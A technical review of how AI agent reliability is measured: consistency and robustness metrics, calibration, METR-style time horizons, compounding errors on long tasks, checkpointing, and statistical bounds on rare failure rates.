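| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools return errors, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
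| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How well stated confidence separates successes from failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together: 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
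| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it failed. An agent with the same success rate that states 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures discriminates perfectly.

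The final version of the study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the earlier audit. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

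The researchers then varied the wording of each task, using five paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other tests, they renamed data fields, changed date and time formats or introduced errors into tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

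Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability of a model's stated confidence to separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened for some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was little better than chance at picking out failures, so users may know roughly how often an agent fails without knowing when. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

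The group's online dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, listed the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and no GPT-6 models were included. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. GPT-5.5's consistency score is 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other, according to its Holistic Agent Leaderboard page.

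Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, ran the agents with only one program on each, and relied on a model to judge safety. They also acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The small number of τ-bench tasks is another weakness. If success varied between tasks as much as in the Microsoft simulation, 26 tasks with five runs each would give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points for accuracy, compared with 2.7 points for the 165 GAIA tasks.

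### What the consistency and predictability scores reward

For a task with an observed success rate of p, the outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed, so an agent that fails every task every time gets the maximum score. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure consistency separately from ability, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

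On the dashboard, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on only 17% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest. The four most accurate agents, with success rates of 75% to 80%, score between 0.81 and 0.87, while the ten in between score from 0.55 to 0.73. When a weak agent improves, it sometimes solves tasks that it used to always fail, so its consistency score can fall. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because consistent failure adds nothing to it.

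According to the dashboard, an earlier version of the metric had a different flaw, a formula error that gave a score of 0 to every task with both successes and failures, even four successes and one failure. The scores of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues first published are therefore the shares of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The corrected formula still gives slightly high scores with so few runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

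The predictability score also depends on accuracy because it uses the Brier score. An agent that states its true average success rate on every task gets 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, although the more accurate agent is no better at recognising its own failures.

### Rewording instructions and injecting faults

Paraphrase tests are convenient because the correct outcome stays the same, so testers can reuse the existing answer key. If they rewrite a customer's request for a £40 refund in five ways, the agent should pay £40 every time. Testers do need to check that each paraphrase has the same meaning as the original.

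In the Princeton study, models differed widely in their sensitivity to wording, but most handled faults and changed data formats well. The high scores on faults are weak evidence that agents can cope with frequent faults, because the agents may have seen few of them. The test triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries. If the tests followed that code, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

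*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined both kinds of test. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o attempted 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, twice under each combination of conditions. Changes to the wording included synonyms, reordered requirements, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The success rate with Gemini fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% on the most heavily altered version.

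Gupta also tested types of fault separately, with 80 runs for each. The agents succeeded in 79 runs when calls timed out, 78 when tools returned incomplete data and 75 when tools refused calls because of a rate limit. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but a difference of three or four runs on the same 20 tasks is too small to establish this. The advice to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark is only a rule of thumb, since the experiments used simulated tools and no production data.

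When tools fail, testers have to decide whether they are measuring the reliability of the agent or of the whole system. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes runs that fail because credit ran out or the test environment crashed, which makes sense when comparing agents. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds should still count such runs when it estimates the reliability of the whole system, because the customer doesn't get the refund.

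### Where the variation comes from

Models can still succeed inconsistently on the same task after random word choice is removed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller open models with the temperature set to zero and other sources of randomness in the models' calculations removed. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three still solved some tasks on only one or two of three runs.

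Unclear instructions had a larger effect in their tests of stronger models. The table shows pass^3 on the original tasks, after cosmetic changes to the computer environment, and with clearer instructions.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |

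Among the declines after cosmetic changes, only Claude's was statistically significant. The researchers based the clearer instructions on the grading scripts, so part of the gains from them may come from telling the agents exactly what the grader would check, which nobody can do for a real customer's request.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how similar an agent's actions are when it repeats a task. Six models performed 19 tasks ten times each (1,140 runs), using simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same call. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. They were less consistent in the details they gave those tools, such as dates and search terms, where similarity averaged 0.69 and fell to 0.52 for ambiguous requests. Of the differences between runs, 60% began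 in the first two steps.

Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the order of tool calls was most consistent, and 61.2% where it was less consistent. Consistency in the details did not predict correctness. Yagubyan therefore suggests monitoring the order of tool calls as an easy warning sign that needs no answer key. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent had called all the necessary tools. The method would also miss the refund agent's fault, because that agent may call the same payment tool in the same order every time and still enter the wrong amount. The amount is one of the details that Yagubyan found to vary harmlessly in other tasks.

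### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. On their dashboard, however, accuracy and overall reliability are closely linked, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents. The most accurate agent beats the least accurate by 63 percentage points on accuracy and by only 0.16 on reliability, but these scales aren't comparable. All 15 agents score at least 0.84 for robustness, and agents that fail consistently get high consistency scores, so even very weak agents start with a fairly high reliability score and have less room to improve.

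Other evidence points the opposite way. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding the causes of 90 failures in online services, with three attempts at each. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved on some attempts and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model therefore mainly improved reliability. This result comes from two models and one kind of work. There was also little room for gains in ability with the two agent programs that allowed investigation over many steps, because Luna already solved about 85% of the cases at least once with them. Results for the two strongest models in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* point the same way, though less clearly on its harder tasks.

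Part of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by average accuracy (pass@1), while Bi and colleagues measure what they call aptitude by the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3). If a new model always solves tasks that its predecessor solved half the time, its accuracy rises but its pass@3 hardly changes. This improvement is a gain in both capability and reliability by Rabanser and colleagues' definitions, but almost entirely a gain in reliability by Bi and colleagues' definitions.

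Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately because a more capable model is certain to be reliable only if it has perfect accuracy. They say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. They add that agents with the same accuracy can differ as the steady and erratic agents do.

When a model almost always solves a set of tasks, repeating them can reveal little inconsistency. At a pass@1 of 0.90, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90, but at 0.99 it must be between 0.92 and 0.99. Changing the conditions can still reveal failures, because high accuracy on a benchmark's original wording doesn't guarantee the same on other wordings. The Gemini agents in *ReliabilityBench* succeeded on about 97% of runs with the original instructions, but they failed almost four times as often when the same tasks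 were heavily reworded.

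## How failures accumulate over long tasks

A task with many steps gives an agent many chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability s, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is s^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it must get about 99.99% of steps right.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
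|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

For the same overall success rate, a task ten times as long needs one more nine at every step.

The formula applies only to steps that depend on one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. The refund agent's 10,000 daily requests are also separate, since one wrong payment doesn't affect the others.

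### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that steps are equally hard, that they fail independently and that the agent can't repair an error. Real tasks violate all three assumptions, and each violation affects the result differently.

For a given average step success rate, a task is less likely to succeed if some of its steps are less reliable than others. If 99 steps never fail and one always does, the average step succeeds 99% of the time but the task never succeeds. Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose steps succeed 98% of the time on half of an agent's 100-step tasks and always succeed on the other half. The average is again 99%, but the agent completes 13% of the hard tasks and all of the easy ones, or 57% overall, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% chance of success.

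An agent that makes a lasting error on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, the rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of success rises to 90%. Repair becomes harder if one error makes the next more likely, although further errors make no difference when a single error already ruins the task.

### Time horizons

Steps are hard to count in realistic work, so METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since the agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

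To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, (t / h)^β equals 1/4, so if β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found almost exactly this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

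Public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, according to METR's November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older task set because it has few very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older set, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

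A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The constant-hazard model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

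success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

For a half-life h, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). A half-life of 27 hours implies horizons of about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%. Beyond 99%, each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten.

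For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while Kwa and colleagues measured 15. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error, but he now thinks that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Ruiqi Zhao (2026) quotes this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and shows that the curve can't establish such a decline.

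Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to decline even when it is constant within every task. In the earlier example, half the tasks had steps that failed 2% of the time and half had steps that never failed. After 100 steps, 88% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average chance of failing at the next step has dropped from 1% to about 0.2%. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Zhao proves that the same curve can arise even when the hazard rises during each task.

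Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. With a constant hazard, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task, so the horizon for succeeding on all four runs should be four times shorter than the horizon for succeeding on one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies a rising hazard, the opposite of Ord's new view. But the model assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a complete one-hour task, which may be false.

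### Why a 99% horizon is hard to predict

Curves that fit similarly near 50% can give very different predictions at 99%. The table starts from a 27-hour horizon and compares the constant-hazard model with METR's type of curve and a Weibull curve. METR's type of curve uses β = 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Weibull curve raises t / h in the constant-hazard formula to a power κ. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and the table uses 0.6.

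| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's type of curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

The predictions differ by a factor of about two at 80%, 17 at 99% and nearly 80 at 99.9%. Even the 80% horizon changed by a factor of about ten when Moss (2026) allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

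Human time is also a poor guide to how hard short tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The task lengths that the constant-hazard model predicts for 99% and 99.9% success both fall in this range. If 23-minute tasks are barely harder than 2.3-minute ones, an agent is unlikely to fail ten times as often on them.

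The human completion times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Flawed tasks, such as those with wrong answer keys, also distort failure estimates, especially for reliable agents. If 1% of the tasks in a test are flawed, they account for about 2% of the failures of an agent that succeeds half the time, but about half of the failures of an agent whose true success rate is 99%. METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not publishing 99% horizons. Measuring them would also require many more tasks, most of them very short.

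METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. Kinniment and colleagues report that the 50% horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 99% horizon grows at the same pace, it would reach 27 hours in about 22 months under the constant-hazard model, or in about three years under the Weibull curve in the table.

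### Measured success on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested how success changes with task length. It gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. As tasks got longer, the average success rate with the standard agent program fell at first and then levelled off.

| Human time | Average success rate |
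|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than task length alone predicts. They treat the second group of tasks as twice as long as the first and the third as four times as long. To predict each model's success rate, they square its rate on the shortest tasks for the second group and raise it to the fourth power for the third. For Qwen3 30B, the predicted rate on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours was 33.0%, but the actual rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, the predicted rate on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes was 28.6%, but the actual rate was 12.1%.

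These two examples aren't typical. On tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. The assumed lengths are also low, because a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as a 5-minute one. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B is 19%, slightly below its actual result. The study clearly shows that success falls on longer tasks, but not that it generally falls faster than the simple formula predicts.

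How much performance fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of each task that agents completed correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of that length need 15 to 25. Someone predicting an agent's reliability on a long job should therefore consider the number of dependent actions as well as how long a person would need.

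Long tasks can also be harder from the beginning. On the shortest tasks, 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before the first subtask was complete, compared with 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute such early failures to errors that lead to more errors, but the first part of a long task may itself be harder. Zhao tested this possibility in four experiments with two open reasoning models. When the models had to carry out twice as many steps, they were less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of this drop in accuracy.

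### Errors that lead to more errors

A model reads its own earlier output as it works, so an error can affect later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning and studies it with a simple task in which models look up numbers and keep a running total. Models made more errors when their history already contained some. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size, but adds that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

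Telling models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns worked better, because they saw fewer old errors. This suits a task like keeping a running total, where only the latest value matters, but it could harm a refund agent that needs to remember what the customer wrote at the start.

Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar pattern in realistic work, using records of 22 models that had attempted 108 tasks three times each. A typical task involved about 20 rounds of tool use. In 515 cases, a model succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others, so neither its ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference.

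For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and measured how closely each run's choice of tools matched the list. Successful runs matched it slightly better than failed ones, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was too small to detect in the first half of each run and became clear only towards the end. A call to a tool outside the list made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

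Lee interprets this as gradual drift that causes failure. Failure could also cause the drift, since an agent that has already made a mistake may try unusual tools to repair it. Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could affect both tool choice and the outcome, and proposes an experiment to settle the question.

He also estimates that checking runs when they are three quarters complete, and restarting the third that match the list least well, would raise that third's success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. Nobody has yet tested this approach in live runs.

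### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to after an error. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. After every ten steps, a perfect check shows whether that segment is correct. If it isn't, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and tries the segment again, up to three attempts in all.

Each attempt at a segment succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or 0.904, and fails with probability 0.096. The chance that all three attempts fail is 0.096³, or about 0.0009. The agent therefore completes all ten segments with probability 0.9991^10, or about 99%.

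| Arrangement | Chance of success | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 37% | 100 |
| One check at the end, up to three attempts at the whole task | 75% | 204 |
| A check every ten steps, up to three attempts at each segment | 99% | 110 |

Checkpoints work so well here because the agent loses at most ten steps of work to an error instead of 100. Splitting the task without checking and retrying would not raise the success rate, since ten segments that each succeed 90.4% of the time still give 37% overall. Khanal and colleagues overlook this when they estimate that splitting very long tasks could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to its short-task rate of 92.9%. If a long task consisted of four short ones, the model would complete all four only 74% of the time.

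The result also depends on the quality of the checks. If each check misses one in ten faulty segments, the overall success rate falls from 99% to 89%, and nearly all of the remaining failures go unnoticed. The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but an agent that misunderstands a segment may fail it every time.

Some actions can't be undone. The refund agent can recalculate an amount as often as necessary, but once it has sent the money, the shop has to ask the customer to return any excess. The check therefore has to come before the payment.

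A checkpoint needs more than saved notes. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad whose contents appeared at every step. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, it helped none of the ten models and made six worse. They suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context space. When an agent starts to behave erratically, they propose restarting it from the last verified checkpoint with a fresh context, which would also keep it from seeing its earlier errors.

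## Estimating a failure rate from test results

Testers who try 1,000 requests and see no failures can conclude that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. To work out how rare, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For 95% confidence, they use a method that gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The standard bounds assume that the test requests are a random sample of real use, that their results are independent, and that the grader makes no mistakes.

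### No failures

If a system fails on each request with probability p, the chance that n independent requests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000, that chance is about 5% when p = 0.3%, and smaller when p is higher. Testers who see no failures in 1,000 requests can therefore rule out failure probabilities above about 0.3%. If they always reason this way, they will wrongly rule out the true value at most 5% of the time.

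For a confidence level C, the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 1 − C:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that there was no risk.

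The refund shop allows one wrong payment per 1,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests with no wrong payments is too small to show that the agent meets this limit, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about three per 1,000. The shop would need 2,995 requests without a wrong payment to show at 95% confidence that the agent is within the limit, or 4,603 at 99%. If the agent's true failure probability were exactly at the limit, it would have only a 5% chance of handling 2,995 requests without a wrong payment.

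*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that produced harmful output on 1 in 1,000 such prompts would have a 59% chance of a clean result.

### Some failures

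If k of the n requests fail, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures equals 1 − C. For one failure, this means solving

(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 1 − C

Statistical software does this for any k, usually under the name Clopper–Pearson or "exact binomial".

For a system that runs continuously, testers count failures over T hours or miles. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The bound on the rate is m / T, where m solves

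e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 1 − C

If the test has no failures, m is again about 3 at 95% confidence. The table gives 95% bounds for a test of 1,000 requests and for a million miles of driving.

| Failures seen | Bound on failure probability, 1,000 requests | Bound on failures per million miles, 1 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6.3 |
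| 5 | 1.05% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 1.69% | 17.0 |

One failure in 1,000 requests suggests a failure probability of 0.1%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is almost five times as high. With ten failures in 1,000 requests, the bound is only 1.7 times the observed rate. The same number of tests therefore lets testers estimate the rate of a frequent failure much more precisely, relative to its size, than that of a rare one.

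*READY or Not* (2026) uses the exact method to calculate a lower bound on how often an AI agent succeeds in the cases it handles without human review. Its test on one benchmark has 375 cases. Even if an agent handled all of them alone and made no mistakes, the test could show only that it succeeds at least 99.2% of the time, at 95% confidence.

### Error bars that vanish

Many AI evaluations report error bars from the normal approximation instead. If the observed failure rate is r, the usual 95% interval is

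r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r) / n)

If a test finds no failures, the normal-approximation interval has zero width, which would mean the system is certain never to fail. One failure in 1,000 trials gives a 95% interval from −0.1% to 0.3%, which includes impossible negative rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in results from a benchmark of 20 questions on tool use. They also simulated tests of systems whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which corrects the normal approximation. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

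That advice suits benchmark scores better than limits on rare failures. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 0.27%, but a system that fails 0.27% of the time has a 6.7% chance of producing that result, more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. The exact bound of 0.30% has at least 95% coverage whatever the true failure probability is, so it is the better choice for showing that a system meets a limit.

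### Starting from a prior belief

A 95% confidence bound describes how often the method errs, not the probability that this particular agent's failure probability is below the bound. Testers can calculate that probability with Bayesian methods, but they must first state a prior, which is how likely they considered each failure probability before the test. Their updated belief after the test is the posterior.

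The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every value of the failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n requests, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). If the test had no failures, the probability that p is below b is 1 − (1 − b)^(n + 1), which gives almost the same limits as the exact method. After 1,000 requests with no failures, there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.30%.

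The same posterior can predict future use. The chance that n clean requests will be followed by n more is the average of (1 − p)^n over the posterior:

∫ (1 − p)^(2n) dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (2n + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For any large n, this is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for continuous running: after t hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another t hours without one. A long clean record therefore supports confidence over a similar period ahead, and much less over a longer one. After 1,000 clean requests, the chance that the refund agent will get through the next day's 10,000 without a wrong payment is only 1,001/11,001, or 9%.

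For some purposes, a prediction about future tasks is more useful than a bound on the failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the chance that it will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile.

The prior matters most when testers see no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that different priors meant to express ignorance can then lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, the Jeffreys prior puts more weight than the uniform prior on failure probabilities near 0 and 1. After 1,000 clean requests, using it instead of the uniform prior halves the average failure probability, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and raises the chance that the next 1,000 are also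 clean from 50% to 71%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with this by repeating the calculation for many priors and reporting the range of average failure probabilities.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that includes everything the testers know. Littlewood and Strigini show that a conclusion may then depend much more on the prior than on the test. In one of their examples, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and its assessors want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. The assessors would have to believe before the test that this chance was already 46%, so the test would barely change their estimate.

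### Cautious claims from strong beliefs

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that IEC 61508 gives a band of failure probabilities for each safety integrity level but sets no required level of confidence that a system lies in its band. Assessors sometimes compensate for their doubts by making a weaker claim than the one they believe. If they are 99% sure that a failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, they may feel safe in treating it as 1 in 1,000.

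Bishop and colleagues calculated what such a belief guarantees. If an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the worst case is that it equals y with probability 1 − x, and that otherwise the system always fails. The overall chance of failure on the next request is then

x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% sure (x = 0.01) that the failure probability p is below 1 in 100,000 (y = 0.00001), the overall chance of failure could be as high as about 1%, ten times the "safe" claim of 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that comes from the expert's 1% doubt, so a stricter y would hardly reduce it. To guarantee an overall chance of at most 1 in 1,000 from the belief that p is below 1 in 10,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure.

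A few tests without a failure quickly improve the guarantee, because even one success rules out a system that always fails. The next table shows the worst-case chance of failure for experts who start out 90% or 99% sure that p is below 0.05%.

| Clean tests | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

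With this method, the refund shop's engineers would need only ten clean requests to bring the worst case below 1 in 1,000 if they started out 99% sure. But that belief would be wrong, since the agent's true failure probability is 0.1%. Even 50 tests would probably not correct it, because the agent has a 95% chance of passing them all. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything except the initial belief, so the engineers need good evidence for that belief.

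The worst case never falls below the experts' original 0.05%, however many clean tests they see, unless they also allow some chance that the system has no faults. If the 99% includes a 90% belief that it has none, 100 clean tests reduce the worst case to 0.008%. A formal proof might justify that belief for a short program, but the belief would be hard to justify for a language model that answers open-ended requests.

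*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends this approach to a monitor that can intervene in a self-driving car's decisions. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. Salako and Muhammad found that if the test records don't distinguish these two failures, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

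### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini explain that aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour implies about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the limit is not excessive. But Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't show that software meets it.

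A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour runs for an average of 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, before it fails. By the rule of three, testers would have to run it for about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Butler and Finelli use a stricter example, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies of that system at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure.

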